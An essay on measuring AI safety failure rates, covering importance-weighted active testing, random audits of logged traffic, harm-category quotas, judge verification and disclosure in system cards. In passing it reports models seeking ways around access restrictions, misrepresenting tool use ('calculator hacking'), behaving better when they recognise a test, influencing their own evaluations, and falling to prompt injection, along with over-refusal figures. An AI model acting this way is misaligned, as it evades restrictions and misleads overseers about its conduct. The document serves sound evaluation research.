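N is again the size of the pool, M is the total number of draws, and q is the probability, just before draw m, of drawing the prompt that came up. At that point N − m + 1 prompts remain, so (N − m + 1)q is the ratio of q to the prompt's probability under a uniformly random draw from them. The developer multiplies each result (1 for a failure, 0 for a safe response) by its weight and averages over the M draws to get the estimate.

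With a single draw, M and m are both 1, so the first fraction equals 1 and the weight reduces to 1/(Nq), as before. If every draw is random, all the weights are 1 and the estimate is the plain average. The same is true if the developer tests the whole pool, because there is then no selection bias to correct.

LURE is called "levelled" because its average weight is 1 at every position in the order of draws. A simpler estimator by Farquhar and colleagues is also unbiased, but it gives early draws more weight for no good reason. With 100 random draws from 1,000 prompts, it gives the first result a weight of about 1.10 and the last a weight of about 0.90.

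Individual weights still change as the pool shrinks. If the selector keeps taking 80% of its draws from the hard prompts, a hard prompt gets a weight of 0.21 on the first of 100 draws and about 0.03 on the last. By then only about 21 hard prompts remain, so each is much more likely to be drawn.

### Choosing prompts to measure a rate

An unbiased estimate is right on average over many repetitions, but a single run can still be far off. The table shows the standard deviation of the estimate, which measures how much it varies from run to run, for 100 draws with the simple weights:

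| Share of draws spent on hard prompts | Weight of an easy prompt | Standard deviation, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (random sampling) | 1 | 2.2 |
| 41% | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 80% | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 95% | 18 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 90 | 9.0 |

Random sampling is inefficient here because it uses 90 draws on easy prompts, which produce about one failure in total, and only ten on the hard prompts, which cause most of the failures. The best split puts 41% of the draws on hard prompts. Random sampling would need about 220 draws to match the precision of 100 draws split this way.

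At 80%, the selector finds far more failures than random sampling but measures the failure rate hardly any better. An easy prompt seldom fails, but when one does, its weight of 4.5 moves the estimate by 4.5 points. (The earlier rule of thumb, by which 100 such draws are worth about 25 unweighted ones, is too pessimistic for this purpose, because most of the failures have small weights.)

Farquhar and colleagues prove that selection can in principle remove the error. Suppose 49 of the 1,000 prompts always fail and the rest never do. If a selector draws only from those 49, with equal chances, the first draw is a failure with a weight of 49/1,000, so a single test gives exactly 4.9%, but building this selector requires already knowing which prompts fail.

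When prompts fail only some of the time, as in the original pool, the ideal selection probability is proportional to the square root of a prompt's failure rate. A hard prompt fails 40 times as often as an easy one, so the selector should be about 6.3 times as likely to draw it, which puts 41% of the draws on hard prompts, as the table shows. Drawing in proportion to the failure rates themselves would put 82% of the draws on hard prompts and give too much weight to the rare failures on easy ones.

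### Every prompt needs a chance of selection

If the selector never draws the 900 easy prompts, the weighted estimate falls to 4.0%, and no weighting can recover the missing 0.9 points. The standard deviation over 100 draws is only 0.5 points, so this wrong estimate looks more precise than any in the table. Without further assumptions, the true rate could be anywhere from 4%, if the easy prompts never fail, to 94%, if they always do.

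The developer can solve this problem by drawing from the whole pool at random with probability ε and following the selector otherwise. Every prompt then has a selection probability of at least ε/N, so no simple weight can exceed 1/ε. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this works even for a rule that always picks the highest-scoring prompt. If a rule would otherwise draw only hard prompts, setting ε to 10% gives each easy prompt a weight of 10 and brings the expected estimate back to 4.9%.

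But the standard deviation is then 3.0 points, higher than with random sampling alone. Making half of the draws random lowers it to 1.5 points, close to the lowest possible.

Very small selection probabilities technically satisfy the condition but give poor estimates. When the selector spends 99% of its draws on hard prompts, an easy prompt has a weight of 90. In about 99 out of 100 runs, no easy prompt fails and the estimate is about 4.0%. In the remaining run, one failure adds 90 percentage points and the estimate is about 94%. The average across runs is 4.9%, but a developer who runs the test once will almost certainly get an estimate of 4.0% that looks stable, with no sign that it omits failures on easy prompts.

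Beygelzimer and colleagues found the same drawback when they used importance weights for training. In their method, a learner sees examples one at a time and requests each label with some probability. If that probability never falls below a minimum P, the learner needs at most 2/P² times as many examples as an ordinary learner. With a minimum of 10%, that is up to 200 times as many. This is a worst case, and their method did much better in experiments, but the guarantee weakens quickly as P shrinks.

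### Active testing of language models

Statisticians call this procedure active testing. A surrogate model that takes less compute to run predicts which test items the target model will get wrong. The developer labels more of those items, then weights the results to correct for the oversampling. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) reduced the compute enough to make this practical for large models. Earlier versions retrained the surrogate as new labels came in. Berrada and colleagues instead used a language model with a few randomly chosen labelled examples in its prompt, and left the surrogate unchanged after that.

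One study tested Llama 2 models on four text-classification tasks, including hate speech detection, with up to 400 labels. Active testing with LURE typically reduced the squared error of the estimate by 25% to 50% compared with random sampling, with a median reduction of 32%. A 7-billion-parameter surrogate worked well for a target model ten times its size.

Results for generated answers are less encouraging. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, adapted LURE to tasks in which the model writes out an answer, and neither of their two versions beat random sampling on any of four benchmarks. They attribute this to the weights. When the surrogate is confident about a question that is difficult for the target, the question has a small chance of selection and therefore a large weight, and a few such questions can dominate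 the estimate. Anantha Ramakrishnan, Saeedi and colleagues (2026), in *Generative Active Testing*, had a similar problem when they selected medical and science questions by the target model's own uncertainty. The overall error was nearly twice that of random sampling, because the model was often confident and wrong. A rule that relied less on the model's confidence had about 40% less error than random sampling.

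Liu and colleagues replaced the individual weights with groups. Neyman allocation, a classical rule from survey statistics, divides the pool into groups and gives each group labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results. In the pool of 1,000, the standard deviations are about 0.49 for hard prompts and 0.10 for easy ones, so the hard prompts get 35 of 100 labels and the easy ones get 65. The developer samples at random within each group, then averages the groups' failure rates, weighting each by the group's share of the pool.

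The true standard deviations are unknown before testing, so Liu and colleagues estimate them with a surrogate. It answers each question ten times, and they sort the questions into five groups by how much the answers disagree. Each group's labelling rate is proportional to

√(s(1 − s)) + 0.75,

where s measures how consistent the surrogate's answers are in that group. The square root is never more than 0.5, so the highest rate is at most about 1.7 times the lowest, and no result gets an extreme weight. Every group also gets at least one label. This reached the same precision as random sampling with 15% to 28% fewer labels, or 22.9% fewer on average. All of the benchmarks had answers that a program could check, and Liu and colleagues expect open-ended answers to be harder because the grading itself is noisy. Judging whether a response is harmful has the same difficulty.

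Another remedy is to apply the weights only to the surrogate's errors. Suppose 10% of the prompts in the pool are hard and 90% are easy. The surrogate predicts failure rates of 30% and 2% respectively, which average 4.8% over the pool. Testing shows that its prediction is 10 percentage points too low for hard prompts and 1 point too high for easy ones. Weighting these errors by each group's share of the pool gives a corrected estimate of 4.8 + 1.0 − 0.9 = 4.9%. The estimate remains unbiased even if the predictions are poor, and good predictions leave only small errors for the weights to magnify.

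*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) combines a correction of this kind with LURE. In tests on four tabular datasets and two image collections, using 500 labels and 1,000 repetitions, the combined method had a lower error than random sampling and plain LURE in almost every case. Plain LURE did worse than random sampling on the image collections, probably because its surrogate predicted the errors badly.

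The predictions can also come from past tests. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses earlier models' results on the same questions to predict a new model's results. A safety team that runs the same prompts on every version of a model already has such records. The paper's method matched the precision of random sampling with as few as a fifth of the questions. By default, it makes 5% of its selections at random, which caps the weights at 20.

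Developers may also want to stop testing as soon as the estimate is precise enough. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid for one look at the data, and a developer who checks after every result has many chances to stop at a misleading interval. *CELEUS* (2026) describes intervals that remain valid however often the developer looks. The method reached its target precision with 54% to 62% fewer tests than the methods it was compared with.

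### What the weights can't correct

All of these methods estimate the failure rate on a fixed pool. In the earlier formula, the weights remove the difference between the selected prompts and the pool, but not the difference between the pool and real use. Even a pool drawn at random from real requests carries some error of its own. *CELEUS* allows for this by widening its interval on each side by

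√(ln(2/α) / (2N)),

where α is the accepted chance that this allowance is too small. With α at 2.5% and a pool of 1,000 prompts, it comes to 4.7 percentage points, almost as large as the failure rate of 4.9%. Testing more of the pool doesn't reduce it. A random pool of 100,000 prompts would bring it down to 0.5 points. For a pool of attack prompts such as WildJailbreak, no allowance of this kind applies, because the pool was never a sample of ordinary requests.

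The developer must also record the selection probability at every draw, since it changes as results come in and is hard to reconstruct later. Thompson sampling makes this fairly easy for categories, because the developer can calculate each one's chance of selection from the results so far, but there is no selection probability to record when a human red-teamer follows a hunch.

The target model has to stay the same throughout the test. If a pipeline retrains the model halfway through, the early results describe a model that no longer exists. Farquhar and colleagues also assume that the model was not trained on the prompts used to test it. (Weighting the training loss is a separate question, and it didn't help the neural networks discussed earlier.)

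The weights correct the mix of prompts but not the judge's mistakes. If the judge catches 90% of real failures and wrongly flags 1% of the other responses, the weighted estimate for the pool would be 5.4% instead of 4.9%. A single mistake can also shift the estimate more, because a false alarm on an easy prompt counts 4.5 times.

Berrada and colleagues had one clear failure of this kind, on a set of film reviews. Of the 45 reviews on which the target model seemed to do worst, 75% had the wrong label. A good surrogate predicts that the target will classify such a review correctly, so the review has a low chance of selection and a large weight. If it is selected, the wrong label makes the target's correct answer count as a serious error. Removing the suspicious examples fixed the problem, but a safety team can't safely do the same, because a surprising failure on an ordinary request may be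 what it needs to find.

### Prompts that were never in a pool

A generator writes new prompts instead of drawing them from a fixed pool, so N has no value and LURE can't be used. The more general weight, p(x)/q(x), can't be calculated either, because nobody knows p(x), the share of real requests with a prompt's exact wording. For a long role-play attack, that share is practically zero. A developer could calculate q(x), the chance that the generator writes the prompt, from the probabilities the generator assigns to each word. But q(x) is almost zero for most ordinary requests, so the non-zero condition fails too.

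A developer can stop generating attacks, treat the collected prompts as a fixed pool, and estimate the failure rate on that pool. This estimate is valid for those attacks, but it can't be converted into a failure rate in use. The attacks can still help estimate that rate indirectly. If they show that a model fails when users mention a certain topic, the developer can sample logged requests on that topic more heavily and weight the results to correct for the oversampling. The estimate then comes from real requests, and the attacks affect only its precision.

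### Forecasting failures too rare to sample

Weighting doesn't help when the model fails none of the tests, because every weighted estimate is then zero. Jones and colleagues avoid this problem in their forecasts by extrapolating from the riskiest queries in a test to the worst query in a much larger set.

Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that, for large n, it roughly follows

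−log Q(n) = c × n^(−k),

where c and k are constants fitted to the ten riskiest queries in the test. For example, suppose that one query in 100 has a failure probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 10⁻⁴. Multiplying n by ten has reduced the exponent from 6 to 4, or by a third. If the pattern holds, the exponent falls to about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The worst query in a deployment of 100,000 would then fail about 1.7% of the time, although a test of 1,000 queries would probably have shown no failures at all.

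The forecasts also give the chance of at least one failure across all queries, which can be high even when each query is fairly safe.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that underestimates can hide real failures, while overestimates waste effort. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, Jones and colleagues' forecasts of the worst query were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method. Their forecasts can still vary a good deal with the choice of test queries, since only ten queries determine the fit.

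The method assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same distribution. Queries chosen by an adaptive search violate this assumption, and Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt to the model. They suggest drawing test queries from past traffic or a small trial release. They also compare forecasting with searching for failures directly, and note that a search can find cases too rare to matter in practice, or miss failures if it covers the wrong queries.

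In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues tracked one specific harmful answer, which leaves out every other way of giving the same information. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, estimate the probability that the response to a single prompt is one a judge would call harmful. They sample responses from an altered copy of the model that gives harmful responses more often, then use importance weighting to correct for the difference. Each response's weight is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

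The non-zero condition also applies here, because the copy must be able to produce every response that the original can. Angell and colleagues can ensure this by mixing the original model's word probabilities into the copy's, much as a developer mixes random draws into a selection rule. Their estimates matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and 500 responses were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Liu, Didier and colleagues shift compute towards risky partial responses but sample only from the original model, so they need no altered copy.

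Angell and colleagues also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could shift the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to how the model will respond when users phrase the same request differently.

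## Safeguards for adaptive red-team pipelines

A developer can keep most of the benefit of searching for failures, and avoid much of the distortion, by letting the search choose only some of the prompts. The plan below divides one round of 10,000 labels, where a label is one verdict on one response. Developers already use most of its parts, but the combination is only a proposal, and the numbers are illustrative.

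| Part of the round | Labels | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Random audit of real requests | 3,000 | Selected prompts don't show how often the model fails in use |
| Quotas of 75 tests in each of 20 harm categories | 1,500 | Early luck can draw the search to a few categories |
| Search directed by failures | 3,000 | Random samples miss rare failures |
| Harmless lookalikes | 1,000 | Training on attacks alone causes over-refusal |
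| Re-scoring of old prompts | 1,000 | Old labels describe an old model |
| Human checks of the judge | 500 | The judge's mistakes enter the data |

A person's verdict costs far more than an automated judge's, so the 500 human checks may be the most expensive part of the round.

### A test that no selector sees

Before the first round, the developer sets aside perhaps 5,000 prompts for evaluation and keeps them out of every selector, generator and training run. The set contains a random sample of real requests, some harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, and attacks from methods the pipeline doesn't use. It guards against high scores that come only from the model's familiarity with prompts the pipeline's search produced.

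Testing the first and last models on this set takes 10,000 labels over the whole project, on top of the other 10,000. The developer shouldn't use the set to choose between candidate models along the way, because the chosen models would gradually fit its particular prompts. Dwork and colleagues demonstrated this effect in a simulation, not on safety data.

Held-out tests are common in safety work. For the fixed jailbreak tests in the GPT-6 Astra system card, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that had produced no training data. It also built some alignment tests after training ended. One of them checks whether the model respects a restriction it meets during office work, such as an access-denied error. At the highest reasoning setting, Astra looked for a way around the restriction in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The stakes were mostly low, but the test found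 a common failure that remained after training.

Frozen test sets become less informative as models improve. By the time of GPT-5, OpenAI's recent models were scoring almost perfectly on its standard set of disallowed requests, so the company introduced a harder set and planned to stop publishing results for the old one. xAI did the opposite for Grok 4.20, reusing the refusal test from Grok 4, which has several thousand prompts in six languages (*Grok 4.20 Model Card*, 2026). Keeping the same test makes it easier to compare models, but a test that every model passes can't detect further progress. A developer who needs a harder set can run both sets on the same model before retiring the old one.

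### The random audit

In each round, the developer draws 3,000 requests uniformly at random from recent use and has the current target model answer each one once. Williams and colleagues describe a way to do this with logged conversations. They cut a conversation off after one of the user's messages and have the new model write a reply in place of the old model's.

Their results are the best evidence for random audits of safety data. They looked at cases where the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release. The replayed random sample predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases, while prompts that earlier models had failed on predicted it in 7.

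The exact rates were harder to predict. Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 types of misbehaviour for GPT-5.4, and overall their forecasts were no better than assuming the previous model's rates would stay the same. The forecasts beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 types whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. The worst miss was "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a browser tool as a calculator but presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, and the measured rate after release was 35.2. Most of the large errors seem to have come from differences between the replay software and the real product rather than from changes in what users asked.

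Tests that replay real requests are also harder for a model to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations came from a test or from real use, it labelled as tests 5.4% of the real conversations, 5.1% of the replayed ones, and at least 98.9% of those from traditional tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so a red-team search could miss failures that occur in real use.

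### What 3,000 clean responses prove

The rule of three applies to a sample of many prompts as well as to repeated responses to one. With 3,000 clean responses, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate r is below about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. (The 3 is ln(20), rounded, and comes from setting the chance of n clean responses, (1 − r)^n, to 5%.) One failure raises the limit to about 0.16%, and three raise it to about 0.26%.

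At a failure rate of 0.1%, a service that handles 10 million requests a day would fail 10,000 times a day, so an audit that finds no failures does not rule out a great deal of harm.

The bound also depends on drawing the 3,000 requests from different conversations, because ten messages from one conversation may all succeed or fail together. In the worst case, 3,000 messages from 300 conversations carry no more information than 300 separate requests, and the bound rises to 1%. Sampling ten responses to each of 300 requests causes the same problem.

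If the judge catches only a share t of the real failures, the limit rises to 3/(nt), so a judge that misses half of them doubles it to 0.2%. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses will flag about 30 in an audit with no real failures, and people need to read those before anyone can call the audit clean.

The audit provides very little information about rarer and more severe harms. Suppose one request in a million leads the model to help someone plan a violent attack. A sample of 3,000 has a 0.3% chance of including such a request. Raising the chance to 95% would take about three million labels, or 1,000 audits of an unchanged model. OpenAI doesn't expect its replay method to measure behaviour that occurs less often than once in 200,000 messages.

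How often an attack has occurred can also be a poor guide to its danger. Once someone finds and shares a working prompt, thousands of people may send it the next day, even if it had never appeared in the logs. Only a targeted search can find such a prompt first, so the plan allocates equal resources to the search and the audit.

### Wasted labels, private logs and changing use

One objection to random audits is that they waste labels. At a failure rate of 0.1%, 3,000 randomly chosen labels will find about three failures, while a directed search using the same number of labels might find hundreds.

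The objection is correct for collecting training data, but the same 3,000 responses also measure over-refusal on ordinary requests, which is usually common enough to estimate well. If the model needlessly refuses 2% of them, the audit will find about 60 cases, and the estimate will usually fall between 1.5% and 2.5%. The audit also checks whether progress against attacks carries over to real use. A developer who needs only a rough limit can cut the audit to 1,000 labels, which raises the limit from 0.1% to 0.3%. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the bias, but leave this to future work.

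Privacy is a harder problem. Williams and colleagues used conversations only from people who let OpenAI improve its models with their data. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from other companies' software, and conversations with attached files. According to the *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, Google's use of people's interactions in training is likewise subject to its privacy policy and user controls. These limits protect users, but they make the sample random only among the conversations a developer may use. Suppose those make up 60% of traffic, and the model fails in 0.05% of them and 0.3% of the rest. The true failure rate is then 0.15%, three times the rate an audit would be expected to find. Labeling more of the permitted conversations won't correct this, so the developer should at least state what the sample leaves out.

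Outside researchers usually have no access to private logs. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, which dates from 2023 and 2024. These forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. In 63.9% of comparisons, the WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often. That is better than guessing, but not reliable enough to base a release decision on.

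Logs also show how people used the previous model, and a more capable model may attract different requests. In the GPT-5.4 study, this mattered less than Williams and colleagues had expected. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product's software, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. However, they studied a series of fairly similar models and warn against assuming the same after a big jump in capability. They suggest using the most recent traffic, and developers can also repeat the audit after release. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) describes a related practice of studying logs after launch to spot emerging patterns of use.

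Audits of agents also need to simulate the agent's tools, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to measure. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools, then showed a third model a real run and a simulated one and asked it to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated run 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing, when the simulator had access to the original conversation, a matching copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network services.

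### Minimum quotas for each kind of harm

Next, the developer runs 75 tests on each of 20 harm categories, regardless of earlier results. This prevents a category from dropping out of the search after a few tests happen to find no failures, as may have happened in CART. If the model fails on 5% of prompts in a category, 75 tests have a 98% chance of revealing at least one failure. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance is only 53%. The drawback is that many of the 1,500 labels go to categories in which the model does well.

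A category can also meet its quota with 75 rewordings of one request, or with prompts that are all in English. Separate quotas for every combination of category and language soon require too many labels. Twenty categories in seven languages make 140 combinations, and 75 tests of each would take 10,500 labels, more than the whole round has.

Random assignment takes fewer resources. *STAR* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, 2024) gave 225 human red-teamers randomly generated instructions. Each set specified a rule to make the model break, how hostile to be, and what kind of use to imitate. For hate speech and stereotypes, it also named a demographic group to target. Randomly assigning 1,500 tests would put about 11 in each of the 140 combinations, which is too few to measure a rate for any one but enough to reveal large gaps.

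STAR collected 8,360 conversations and plotted a sample of them with samples from two earlier red-teaming projects, placing conversations with similar meanings close together. On visual inspection, STAR's conversations were less clustered. This is evidence that quota-like instructions improve the coverage of safety data, but the study didn't test whether the resulting data make a model safer.

Quotas have the same gaps as the taxonomy they are based on. STAR plotted its red-team conversations alongside real conversations that users had flagged for undesired behaviour. About 30% of the flagged conversations fell into a group about advice and recommendations, and 13% into one about software and image analysis, compared with 1% and 0% of the red-team conversations. Two groups about bias and racism, which the instructions had emphasised, held 42% of the red-team conversations. Users may flag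 a reply simply because it is unhelpful, so the gap doesn't consist entirely of missed harms, but it shows how much a taxonomy can differ from what users complain about.

Adding one category to a safety test can change how safe a model appears. *Section 8*, a set of notes on Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists illegal and controlled substances as a new category in the company's tests. Mythos Preview failed on more than 25% of the harmful requests in that category, while the earlier Opus 4.6 failed on less than 5%. Across all categories, 97.84% of Mythos Preview's responses were harmless, compared with 99.27% for Opus 4.6. Almost the entire gap came from the new category, so the two models would have looked about equally safe without it.

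The random audit partly makes up for this weakness, because it can turn up failures that fit no category. User reports can do the same, though they too come from some groups more than others. Gaikwad proposes separate measures for how efficiently testers search the known harms and how quickly they find new kinds. A team scored only on the first has little incentive to extend its list of known harms.

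### Search with more than one selector

The developer uses the target model's failure profile to choose the next 3,000 test prompts. This may help, since Liang and colleagues found that adaptive search for safety data made a small model safer than uniform search did. To keep the data from fitting one model too closely, the developer can choose 1,500 of the prompts based on the target's own failures and 750 based on the failures of each of two models from other families.

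A mixture of selectors finds fewer failures, but the resulting dataset is more likely to be useful for a successor model. If the target fails on 30% of the prompts chosen from its own profile and 15% of those chosen from the others, moving 1,500 labels from the first group to the second loses about 225 failures. The evidence that the dataset would be more useful comes mostly from text classification and a few experiments with attack prompts. Those experiments tested one selector at a time, so the benefit of a mixture is an inference.

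OpenAI's results for prompt injection, in which an attacker uses malicious instructions to try to take control of an agent, give another reason to involve an outsider. OpenAI trains its models against its own automated attackers. When it hid GPT-Red's attacks in material that an agent reads, 0.21% succeeded against Astra, compared with 3.77% against Sol, a 94% reduction. The security company Gray Swan ran a separate test with 1,810 attacks of its own, allowing 15 attempts at each scenario, and the success rate fell from 27.0% to 8.5%, a 69% reduction. The tests used different scenarios and counted attempts differently, so familiarity with the attacker explains at most part of the gap between the two reductions. Still, a developer with only the first result would probably have overestimated the improvement.

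The judge should come from a different model family than the target, to reduce the chance that they share blind spots. Even models from different companies may share some, because they learn from much of the same text and sometimes from one another's output. VentureBeat reports that Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that was evaluating it. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could influence its own tests this way, but didn't think the risk was significant because it had seen no evidence of dangerous goals.

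### A record of every selection

For each test, the developer records the prompt, the part of the round it belongs to, the selector, the selection probability at that moment, the versions of the target and the judge, and the response. The record includes safe responses as well as failures. It takes little storage and lets the developer correct for uneven sampling with the weights described earlier.

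Reconstructing this information afterwards is often impossible. Chouldechova and colleagues found that red-teaming papers often define their success rates ambiguously, and that the accompanying code often omits the calculation. They ran new experiments for their case study because the logs from earlier ones weren't detailed enough.

The search draws one prompt in ten at random from the pool to keep every prompt's selection probability above zero. Prompts from a generator or a human red-teamer are recorded as having no usable probability, and the developer leaves them out of any rate estimate. The theory behind the weights is sound, but most experiments with them used classifiers or questions with checkable answers instead of safety data.

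### Harmless lookalikes

The developer devotes 1,000 labels to harmless lookalikes of the round's attacks and uses them in both testing and training. The lookalikes have the most direct support of any safeguard here, because they greatly reduced over-refusal in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, although somewhat more attacks succeeded.

Harmless lookalikes of earlier attacks may not resemble the latest ones, so each round needs new lookalikes. Some can also turn out to be harmful, and training the model to answer those does damage. Zheng and colleagues add lookalikes to ReSI's training data when a candidate refuses too many harmless requests. After the full process, the share of harmless test requests answered rose by 2.8 percentage points for the Qwen model and 2.0 for DeepSeek, and fell by 2.8 for each of the other two models. ReSI changes many things at once, so these figures don't isolate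 the effect of the lookalikes.

### People who check the judge

Suppose the judge flags 1,000 of the round's other 9,500 responses as harmful and passes 8,500. Human reviewers then read a random 250 from each group. If they find that 50 of the 250 flagged responses are harmless, about 200 of the 1,000 flags are wrong.

If five of the 250 passed responses are harmful, the judge has missed about 170 failures among the 8,500. The sample is small, so the true number could be from about 55 to 390. Even if the reviewers find none, there could still be up to about 100, by the rule of three. Reviewing only the flagged responses can't reveal any of the failures the judge missed, though many developers will be tempted to do this because problems are easier to find there.

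Reviewers also disagree with one another. In STAR, two people rated each conversation on a four-point scale and explained their ratings. If the ratings differed by two points or more, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. Medical professionals rated the medical conversations, and people from the targeted demographic group rated hate speech. Using this method would at least double the cost of the 500 checks.

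Several teams have checked judges on safety data, including Liang and colleagues, whose reviewers read both "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts. None of them measured how much correcting the judge improves the trained model. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each target model. They cite Claude 2.1, an older Anthropic model with a distinctive way of responding safely. Two judges often mistook its safe responses for harmful behaviour, an error they seldom made with other models.

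### Re-scoring when the model changes

After training produces a new target model, the developer reruns 1,000 prompts from the archive. Half are prompts on which the previous model failed, and half are prompts it answered safely. The first half shows which old failures remain, and the second can reveal failures that training introduced. The developer should also rerun the previous model on the same prompts, because some results may change between runs by chance rather than because of training.

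Developers already do some of this on safety data. For example, OpenAI tested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods. But an archive contains only prompts that somebody has already tried, so developers still need to search for new attacks on the new model. If the judge changes too, they should have the new judge grade some old responses to avoid mistaking stricter grading for a less safe model.

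### What developers disclose

Of the system cards discussed here, OpenAI's Astra card gives the fullest account of selection. Besides the warning about benchmarks built on earlier models' failures, it gives a similar warning about its tests of factual errors, which use conversations that users had flagged. It also reports a replay of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. OpenAI describes this as evidence mainly about internal use, because its employees' tasks differ from its customers'.

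Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports both harmful responses and over-refusal. It also lists declines that an overall average could have hidden, including in conversations about suicide and self-harm. Anthropic says changes to the instructions on its website largely fixed these problems. The notes on Mythos Preview give sample sizes of 5,000 prompts per category in the standard tests and 1,000 in the harder ones.

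Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* states that its internal safety results come from automated tests, not human red-teaming. It reports them only as increases or decreases in performance. Readers can't tell from the change alone whether a two-point improvement is a drop in the failure rate from 40% to 38% or from 3% to 1%.

Outside reviewers depend on these choices. In its analysis of the Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card, the Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, compared system cards from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for transparency and verifiability. It did not test the models, so it could assess only what the companies had written down.

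A report on adaptive testing should disclose at least the following:

- what each failure rate estimates, including the harms covered, the attacker's resources, the definition of a failure and the number of attempts
- where the prompts came from, which models' failures selected them, and with what probabilities, if anyone recorded them
- the number of tests and failures in every category and language, including those with no failures
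- the size and source of the random audit, the users and products it leaves out, and the upper limit on the failure rate
- which prompts and attack methods the developer kept out of training, and how often it used them to choose between models
- the judge's error rates on flagged and unflagged responses, for each target model
- over-refusal on ordinary requests and on harmless lookalikes
- new results for earlier models on the same prompts, with the same judge
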